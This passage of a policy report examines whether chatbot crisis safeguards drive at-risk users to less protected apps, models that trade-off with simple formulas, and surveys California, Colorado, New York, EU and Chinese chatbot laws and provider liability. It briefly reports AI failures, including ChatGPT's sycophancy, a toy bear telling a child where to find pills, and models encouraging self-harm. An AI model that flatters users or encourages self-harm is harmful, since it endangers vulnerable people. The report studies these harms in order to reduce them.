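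Routing caused another dispute that September because it could switch models mid-chat, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one user who complained of "secret safety routers" and thought adults should choose a model based on their own risk tolerance.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put this at roughly 100,000 people and reported that some were setting up their own version through the API, but did not say how many.

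The largest study of the protest, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), measured what people wrote about rather than what they did. It collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify. Of these, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, such as other services or the API, and 7.9% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model behaved.

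The 2.3% doesn't measure how many people moved, because people who had quietly left for another app had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, and some of those who posted about alternatives may have stayed. Wu also hasn't yet checked the sorting of posts by subject against human judgement.

### Why people end up in other apps

**Some users leave to avoid a safeguard.** About a fifth of the posts that made a specific demand called on OpenAI to stop or reverse changes such as routing and safety restrictions. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that when a chatbot abruptly ends an intimate conversation with a scripted referral to 988, a distressed user may feel rejected and be left without support. That would give them a motive to leave when they most need help, though the argument doesn't show how often users do.

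People who go straight to the API lose ChatGPT's helpline messages, routing and alerts. If they go back to GPT-4o, they may also get a less safe model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with later models on 2,100 responses and found that safety, including crisis detection, had changed but empathy had not. Some other apps also have restrictions. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, found that filters and moderation were a central complaint about companion apps too.

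**Others leave for a lower price or a particular persona.** *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protest in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general.

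When these users did move, many seem to have chosen another first-party app. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) describes people on social media advising each other to recreate their AI partners on another model, most often Claude. This evidence is anecdotal. Claude.ai has a crisis banner, so someone who moved there would lose some of ChatGPT's features but keep some protection.

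Wrapper apps also tried to attract these users. According to Product Hunt's *Lazarus AI Chat* (2026), a service offering GPT-4o with a free tier launched three days before the model's retirement. Its listing showed three followers. That isn't a count of its users, but the app's existence doesn't show that many people wanted it.

Wrappers could not offer quite the same GPT-4o for long. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that the chat version would leave the API on 16 February, while other versions stayed. Fans considered the remaining version a poor substitute, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*, which relayed a WIRED report. The oldest of the remaining versions was due to leave the API on 23 October, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported in Chinese. A blog post, Digital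 Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), says GPT-4o will leave the API on 14 January 2027. If that is right, people who moved to keep this model will soon have to move again.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who disliked ChatGPT's flattery and often switched to competing systems because of it. Making ChatGPT less flattering could therefore keep some users, though it could also drive others away.

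**Many people who use wrapper apps may never have used ChatGPT.** Children with talking toys and pupils with school-supplied chatbots didn't choose them over ChatGPT. Some adults probably picked the first chat app they saw in an app store. ChatGPT's safeguards neither protect these people nor drive them away, so their lack of protection isn't an argument against the safeguards. Nobody has counted these users, but they could easily outnumber the other two groups.

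The reasons for switching overlap. A former GPT-4o user may miss the persona, resent the routing and like the price of a new app. To measure a safeguard's effect, a researcher would need to know how many more people left than would have left without it.

### When movement cancels the gain

A simple formula gives the point at which movement cancels a safeguard's benefit. Suppose that, without the safeguard, an at-risk user has a probability p0 of getting a helpful response. The safeguard raises this to p1 for those who stay. It also causes a share s of at-risk users to move to an app where the probability is p2, which is lower than p0. The average probability is then

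(1 − s) × p1 + s × p2

The safeguard still helps on balance if this is greater than p0, which means that

s < (p1 − p0) / (p1 − p2)

With illustrative values of 0.5 for p0, 0.7 for p1 and 0.3 for p2, the limit is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the safeguard helps if fewer than half of at-risk users leave. If 100 of 1,000 at-risk users left, 630 of the 900 who stayed and 30 of the 100 who moved would get a helpful response. The total would be 660, compared with 500 without the safeguard.

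The limit depends heavily on how much the safeguard achieves:

| Situation | p0 | p1 | p2 | Share who can leave before the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Safeguard that barely helps | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 9% |
| New app as good as the old one without the safeguard | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Ten-point gain, with a much worse new app | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 16% |

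The last row uses the rates at which general assistants and companion apps referred a teenager to a specific resource in the study by Brewster and colleagues. The 0.63 is an assumption. Users switching apps is a much bigger problem if they go from ChatGPT to a typical companion app than if they go to Claude.

GPT-4o's retirement allows a rough estimate of how many at-risk users might move. If all of the 0.1% of users who still chose the model had left for unprotected apps, and they were 20 times as likely to be at risk as everyone else, they would have made up only about 2% of ChatGPT's at-risk users. This estimate leaves out people who had given up earlier and people who preferred other models but objected to routing, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to reach 50%.

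### If the people who leave are at higher risk

The formula treats every missed chance to help as equally harmful. That is probably wrong, because the people who trigger safeguards most often may also be the most unwell and the most annoyed by them.

A weight, w, can represent how much more harm a mover suffers from losing a helpful response than a person who stays would. The condition becomes

s < (p1 − p0) / [(p1 − p0) + w × (p0 − p2)]

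With the illustrative values, the strong safeguard's limit falls from 50% to 25% if the harm is three times as great, and to 17% if it is five times as great. A strong safeguard can therefore still reduce harm overall if a fair share of vulnerable people move to unprotected apps. The safeguard that barely helps can't, because its limit is about 2% when the harm is five times as great.

There is little evidence on whether people who left ChatGPT were at higher risk than those who stayed. The #keep4o community published its own survey of 604 people and claimed that GPT-4o's retirement would disproportionately harm people with disabilities. The campaigners had an interest in this result and the respondents chose to take part, so the survey can't show whether the risk differed.

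Someone who moves to an app that never interrupts may talk to it for longer, which gives it more chances to respond badly. Others may use both apps and take only their darkest conversations to the unprotected one, so OpenAI would see an active customer who seems content. A few may stop using chatbots, which could be good if they talk to a friend instead but bad if they talk to nobody.

### What age checks on websites show

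Researchers have measured this kind of movement between pornography websites. Twenty-five American states have passed laws since 2023 that require the sites to check users' ages. Pornhub responded by blocking all users in most of these states, while two of its largest competitors ignored the laws.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 American internet users, comparing states as the restrictions arrived at different times. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites:

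- 50 were on sites that never restricted access
- 30 continued on restricted sites, because users hid their location with a virtual private network (VPN)
- 10 moved to sites without restrictions
- 10 stopped

The restrictions affected only half of the hours. Of those, 60% continued through VPNs, 20% moved to other sites and 20% stopped. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25. The panel included only adults, and the researchers could not see private browsing.

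*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* used search data instead. Three months after a law passed, searches for a major site that complied had fallen by about 51%, while searches for one that did not comply had risen by 48.1%. Searches for VPN services had risen by 23.6%. These figures don't show that nearly everyone moved, because the percentages start from different totals and search data can't show whether the same person switched sites. Search services also estimate location from a user's internet connection, so someone using a VPN may seem to have left the state. Brown and colleagues' figures are a better guide to how much activity moved.

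Their 20% is not an estimate of s for chatbots. Pornhub's users faced a complete block, while a ChatGPT user who sees a helpline message can ignore it and keep typing. A chatbot that someone has confided in for months is also harder to replace than an adult site. Both differences suggest that a helpline message would drive away fewer people. Compulsory identity checks or alerts to relatives might drive away more, but neither effect has been measured.

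Two of the findings are still useful. Half of the time was already spent on sites that never restricted access, so the people a safeguard never reaches may matter more than those it drives away. Most of the affected activity stayed on the same sites, with users evading the restriction. ChatGPT users can do something similar by giving a false age or avoiding words they think will trigger a safety response.

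If a share c of at-risk users stay but evade the safeguard, their chance of a helpful response remains p0, and the limit becomes

s < (1 − c) × (p1 − p0) / (p1 − p2)

With the illustrative values, the limit on movement falls from 50% to 40% if 20% evade the safeguard. It falls further if people hide their distress so well that ChatGPT responds worse than before.

### The fear of losing users

A provider may weaken a safeguard because it expects the safeguard to drive users away. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Code Red Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives declared a "code orange" in October 2025. They worried that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year-end. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it would relax some restrictions. OpenAI was clearly under commercial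 pressure, but the timing doesn't prove that this led it to relax them.

OpenAI has previously changed ChatGPT's routing after a reported drop in use, though the evidence is more about speed than safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cited an unnamed source who said GPT-5's general router had reduced daily use because reasoning models could take minutes to answer hard questions. That router chose models for all kinds of questions, not just sensitive ones. But distressed people probably dislike waiting as much as anyone else, so a fast safeguard should lose fewer users than a slow one.

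A drop in daily users is also a poor measure of harm, because some of the missing users may have switched to Claude and others may have gone to sleep instead of chatting. If OpenAI withdrew the safeguard in the illustrative example because 10% of at-risk users were leaving, it might regain those 100 people, but 160 fewer of the original 1,000 would get a helpful response.

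## Who the law holds responsible

Providers' contracts don't require a wrapper app to show a helpline, so a distressed user's protection may depend on the law. The new American chatbot laws put most duties on the company that offers the chatbot to the public. For a wrapper app, that is normally the developer, even though another company trained the model.

### California's two chatbot laws

California's SB 243, which has applied since 1 January 2026, puts the duties on the *operator*, the person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). An operator without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm may not let its chatbot engage with anyone. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline.

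This duty covers adults as well as minors, and the law has no exception for small companies.

SB 243 doesn't specify a banner, so a reply from a model trained to mention 988 might count as a notification. But the operator must also publish details of its protocol on its website and, from July 2027, report each year how many referral notifications it has issued. A thin app can't count its referrals without software that detects them. Operators must also measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods", a term SB 243 doesn't define.

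Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), lawmakers called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which supported the bill.

The bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must also:

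- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and reduce them
- maintain a crisis response protocol that refers children to a crisis service
- switch off memory of earlier conversations and push notifications by default, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day, with only a parent able to change these settings
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support

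If the operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar service, or do both. A small developer can choose the second option, because a button that calls a helpline needs no staff. The weakness is that a developer who never monitors conversations may never determine that anyone is in danger, although the developer must still refer children to a crisis service under the rest of its protocol.

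An operator that excludes children has much less to do under SB 1119. It must determine users' ages and publish how it does so. SB 243's suicide protocol still protects its adult users.

SB 1119 repeals SB 243's special rules for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis. On a plain reading, neither law will require companion apps to send minors break reminders during those six months. The suicide protocol will still apply.

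SB 1119 also requires independent child-safety audits, with the first due by January 2029. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers nearly every thin wrapper.

### Which apps count as companions

Both laws apply only to a "companion chatbot", defined as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, adapts its replies much as a person would, and can meet a user's social needs, "including by" showing human-like traits and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Three hypothetical apps show how this wording affects which products are covered.

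A companion app that remembers its user's name, job and troubles is clearly covered. So is the two founders' "supportive friend" app from earlier, which tells the model to remember what matters to each user. SB 243 already requires the founders to have a crisis notification for both the 15-year-old girl and the 40-year-old man.

A thin general chat app that keeps no memory between conversations is a harder case, because its developer could argue that it can't "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Eichen and Leong's reading supports this argument. They think the laws are likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots, provided that the chatbots can recall past interactions and meet social needs when prompted.

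The law may still cover an app that keeps no memory between chats, for two reasons. First, it doesn't define an "interaction". If each message counts as one, an app that resends the history within a single chat can sustain a relationship across interactions for an evening. Second, "including by" may introduce examples of how a chatbot meets social needs, rather than conditions that every chatbot must satisfy. But a court might well find that reading too broad, since it would cover almost any fluent chatbot. Until a court decides, a developer who relies on the lack of memory is taking a risk to avoid displaying a helpline, which would cost very little.

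A shop's customer-service bot is normally outside both laws, because SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service. If a customer tells the bot that she wants to die, neither law requires a referral. A shop could lose the exclusion if it gives its bot a name and a personality and encourages customers to come back for a chat, because the bot may then no longer be used only for customer service.

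The definition creates a bad incentive because a developer may be able to avoid the suicide protocol by removing memory, even though the app needs a record of earlier chats to detect that someone is getting worse. SB 1119 handles this better for children. It requires memory to be off by default but doesn't count information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" as memory, which seems to allow something like OpenAI's safety summaries.

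### Whether an API provider is an operator

OpenAI is an operator when it offers ChatGPT to Californians, assuming ChatGPT meets the definition. It is less clear whether OpenAI is also the operator of a companion app that another company builds on its API, because neither law mentions model suppliers.

The wording suggests that the developer is responsible. A provider that sells API access makes a model available to a developer, who then makes a chatbot available to users. The duties in SB 1119 also make sense only for a company that controls the app. A provider can't switch off push notifications in another company's app or link a child's account there to a parent's.

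However, both companies arguably make the chatbot available in an ordinary sense, because no wrapper app works without its provider. This argument is stronger when the provider also stores the conversations, as OpenAI and Google now do, because the relationship with the user then exists partly on the provider's servers. It is stronger still if the provider hosts a finished chatbot and the other company adds only a name and a logo.

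The narrower reading seems right for ordinary API sales. Treating every provider as an operator would give providers duties they couldn't carry out without taking over their customers' apps. But under the narrower reading, neither law requires a provider to ask whether a companion app has a protocol before selling it access to a model.

### How an age signal reaches a small app

Small developers have rarely had a reliable way to learn a user's age. California's Digital Age Assurance Act is meant to give them one from January 2027. The amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) sets out the process:

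1. When an adult sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the birth date or age of its main user.
2. When someone downloads and opens an app on that device, the developer must request an age signal from the operating system or the app store.
3. The signal places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal.

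Operating-system companies have until July 2027 to ask for the user's age on devices set up before 2027. A developer with clear and convincing information that the age signal is wrong must use that information instead.

This could help a thin app a great deal. Two founders with no identity-checking service would learn that a user is 15 without seeing a document or learning her name. They could also no longer claim that they didn't know her age. But the signal is only as accurate as the age the adult enters, and it describes the device's main user, so a child who borrows her mother's phone will look like an adult.

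The model provider doesn't receive the signal automatically. The act covers apps that people download and excludes software components that aren't themselves offered to consumers through an app store, so a model reached through an API seems to fall outside it. The developer could include the age bracket in the system prompt to identify the user as a teenager, but the act forbids developers from sharing the signal with a third party for a purpose that the act doesn't require.

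It is unclear whether a provider that processes messages on a developer's behalf counts as a "third party" here. A cautious developer could avoid the problem by sending teenagers' messages with a stricter system prompt that doesn't mention age. California would do better to say explicitly that developers may share a user's age bracket with their model provider for safety purposes. Otherwise, a privacy rule could prevent the model from adapting its responses to children.

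Websites are a larger gap. *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), an April analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that lawmakers planned to have browsers pass the signal to some websites. TechNet, an industry group, objected that online services had no clear or uniform way to do this. Lawmakers removed the browser and website provisions. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, welcomed the removal because it regards the whole scheme as a threat to anonymity and free speech.

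A companion chatbot that people reach through a browser may therefore get no age signal. Eichen and Leong explain that its operator must instead meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The Attorney General's proposed rules under that law would accept methods such as facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own statement of age. This is a heavy burden for a small web app. The operator can avoid it by treating everyone as a child, but adults would then also face the one-hour session limit unless the operator actually knew they were adults.

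### The ban on chatbot toys

Talking toys have no app store and usually no screen. From 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031, California's SB 867 prohibits anyone from making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867*.

The ban covers products for children under 16 to play with. As the National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) points out, a toymaker can comply only by changing the toy so that it no longer meets the definition of a companion chatbot. Adding filters, parental controls or time limits isn't enough.

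SB 867 uses the same definition as SB 243, so it has the same weakness. The maker of a toy like FoloToy's Kumma bear could remove the toy's memory and argue that it can no longer sustain a relationship. The toy might still tell a child where to find pills, as Kumma did. The definition suits a law about emotional dependence better than one about dangerous answers.

The ban doesn't obviously apply to the company that supplies the model, because that company neither makes nor sells the toy. It does cover retailers, which makes this law easier to enforce than one on apps. A foreign toymaker may ignore a letter from California, but a large retailer with stores there probably won't.

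### Colorado and New York

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), signed on 29 May 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, covers a service that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation". A thin chat app fits that description whether or not it remembers its users. Its operator must estimate users' ages, disclose that the service is AI, have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and report on that protocol to the Attorney General each year.

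Lawmakers also widened the definition of an operator. The Colorado General Assembly's earlier wording covered a person who "develops and makes publicly available" the service, so a wrapper's owner might have argued that OpenAI developed it. The Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* added anyone who "offers" such a service to a consumer, so the owner can no longer rely on that argument.

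The first half of the definition could still cover some suppliers. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would extend "makes publicly available" to offering a service "to a third party through sale, licensing, or other means". A company that builds a complete chatbot and licenses it to other brands would probably be an operator. A company that sells only API access has a better defence because, under the draft, a service accessible to the general public is one that consumers can use directly through a product.

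The draft is also unusually specific about detecting a crisis. It defines "repeated or severe crisis indicators" as signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm risk that recur throughout a user's interactions or reflect heightened risk. It defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have tested and validated, and gives as an example the Columbia scale, which was used in the test of 29 mental-health apps. If the final rules keep this wording, a developer could struggle to show that a score from a general moderation classifier is enough. The developer would also need some record of earlier interactions to notice recurring signs. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a comment period running until 26 October 2026.

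New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. It defines a companion more narrowly than California's law does, as a system that retains information from earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal life. The National Law Review describes two further New York bills. One would stop chatbot operators from offering minors certain unsafe features, and the other would suspend for five years the manufacture and sale of toys containing AI companions.

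| Invented app | California | Colorado | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion with memory | Covered | Covered | Covered if it also asks unprompted questions about emotions |
| Thin chat app without memory | Arguable | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Customer-service bot | Not covered if used only for that | Unclear; the amendment exempts some features of other software | Not covered if used solely for that |

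Colorado's definition is the best of the three for a user in distress, because her danger doesn't depend on whether the app remembers her between conversations. The definition is so broad that developers of some harmless apps will also have to write a suicide protocol. That seems reasonable if a small app can satisfy the rule with a helpline message, but less so if Colorado requires every app to use clinically validated methods.

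### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act explicitly divides duties between the model provider and the app developer. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give companies that build it into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that puts a chatbot on the market under its own name is the provider of that AI system and must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The act also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm.

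None of these rules specifically requires a helpline, so a teenager in Lisbon who confides in a thin wrapper has a weaker claim to a crisis referral than one in Denver will have in 2027. But the EU gives model providers direct legal duties towards developers, which the American chatbot laws above don't. A requirement to explain the model's limits could be useful if it led providers to tell developers how their models respond to suicidal users.

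China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, come from a different regulatory tradition. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft put the duties on whoever provided the service to the public. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and the company had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. This goes well beyond California's rules, which allow a button that calls a helpline. A two-person company would struggle to have someone available at one in the morning, and the false alarms discussed earlier would have more serious consequences.

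### Suing the model provider

A chatbot statute is only one source of responsibility. A bereaved family can also sue under ordinary product-liability or negligence law, and may prefer to sue the model provider if the developer has no money.

The provider's natural defence is that it supplied a component. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes a component supplier liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The idea is that a company selling a sound, general-purpose part shouldn't have to police every product that contains it.

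The defence is much better for some failures than for others:

- If the model encourages a user to kill herself under a neutral system prompt, her family can say that the component was defective. The dangerous words came from the model.
- If the model replies well but the app shows no helpline and alerts nobody, the missing feature belongs to the developer's design. The provider would normally be liable only if it had helped to design the app.
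- If the developer told the model never to break character, both companies contributed. The family could argue that a safe model should resist such an instruction, and OpenAI's own root rules support that argument.

Continuing to sell an older model creates a further difficulty for the provider, because a family could argue that it knew of a safer alternative. OpenAI has published figures showing that later models respond more safely to users in distress. The provider could reply that it had advised developers of apps for minors to use its newest models, and that the developer chose a cheaper one.

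The best-known test of supplier liability is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit that also named Google as a defendant. The plaintiff's 14-year-old son died by suicide after using the companion app Character.AI. In May 2025 the judge let her pursue the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component part, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible.

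*Garcia* shows that a court may take the component argument seriously, but it is a poor guide to ordinary API sales. Character.AI's founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google, and the mother alleged that Google was closely involved in the app. A provider that sells API access to an unknown developer with an email address and a payment card is far less involved. It would be strange if this distance protected the provider completely, because it could then reduce its liability by asking developers fewer questions. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the provider took reasonable care in supplying a model for an obviously risky use.

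Whether software counts as a product is still contested. The National Law Review argues that this matters less when the software is inside a physical product such as a toy, and that the choice of model, the prompts and the memory settings may all become evidence about the design. It adds that a breach of SB 867 wouldn't automatically prove a design defect.

Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as the privacy group EPIC explains. This applies to both the provider and the developer, though each can presumably still argue that the other is responsible.

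A revised EU product-liability directive makes responsibility clearer. It treats software as a product, extends liability to the maker of a defective component, and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Families will still have to prove a defect and a causal link, which is difficult when a suicide has several causes.

### The case of Snap's My AI

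Snap launched My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat, in 2023 using OpenAI's technology. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it had referred to the Department of Justice a complaint against Snap alleging that the chatbot posed risks and harms to young users. The announcement didn't accuse OpenAI. The FTC didn't publish the complaint, and Andrew Ferguson, who became its chairman days later, opposed the referral. The referral is therefore weak evidence of how the agency would treat a similar app now.

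Utah's lawsuit against Snap, filed in June 2025, also included claims about My AI. Both cases suggest that regulators start with the company whose name is on the app. That approach makes sense for Snap, which is large, well known and able to pay for safeguards, but it would work badly against an app whose developer is hard to identify.

The FTC has also looked at suppliers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Snap, OpenAI, Google's parent company and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The orders sought information and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The FTC could use the same power to ask providers which companion apps buy access to their models, which no public source shows.

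### Finding the operator

California's laws apply to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state, whether that is OpenAI, a Singapore toymaker or a Turkish app company. But to enforce them, a prosecutor has to learn that the app exists, identify its owner and collect a penalty.

The penalties could be large. SB 1119 allows up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a small app negligently failed 1,000 Californian children, the maximum would be

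1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million

Large penalties deter established companies more than the tiny companies that are least likely to have a crisis feature. A profitable company would take a large penalty seriously, but two founders with $20,000 in the bank would close the app, and a foreign developer with no American assets might ignore the judgment.

Private lawsuits can help where prosecutors lack time. Under SB 243, anyone injured because of a violation can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. This right should also apply to toys, because lawmakers placed the toy ban in the same part of the code. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected such suits in an early analysis, *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm can sue over failures in the crisis protocol. But the family first has to connect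 the harm to the app, which parents can't do if they don't know their child was using it.

Neither California law creates a register of operators. SB 243's annual reports will identify operators that comply, but will be of limited use for finding those that don't. The version of SB 1119 that the Senate Committee on Appropriations analysed in May 2026 would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data and required an annual public report on the audits. The final law keeps full audit reports submitted to the Attorney General confidential, but operators must publish summaries. It also requires the Attorney General to set up a public complaints system by 2028.

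Colorado may have few resources for this work. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), which estimates the act's cost to the state, forecasts only a minimal increase in state workload. That is plausible if most operators comply voluntarily, but it doesn't suggest that the state will actively search for obscure apps.

Regulators would do better to work through the companies that small developers depend on. App stores know who publishes each app, and from 2027 Apple and Google should be able to see which apps never request an age signal. A regulator could ask them which of those are chat apps. Shops can remove banned toys from sale. Model providers know who pays for each API account, even if they don't know what the customer is building.

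SB 243 already requires operators to publish details of their suicide protocol online. A state could also require providers to ask every developer of a consumer chat app for a link to that page before the app goes beyond a small number of users. Software could check that the page exists, and the provider could cut off API access for developers who don't supply one. A few developers would lie, and others would move to open-weight models. But the risk of losing access would give foreign developers a reason to comply even if they have nothing to fear from a Californian court.
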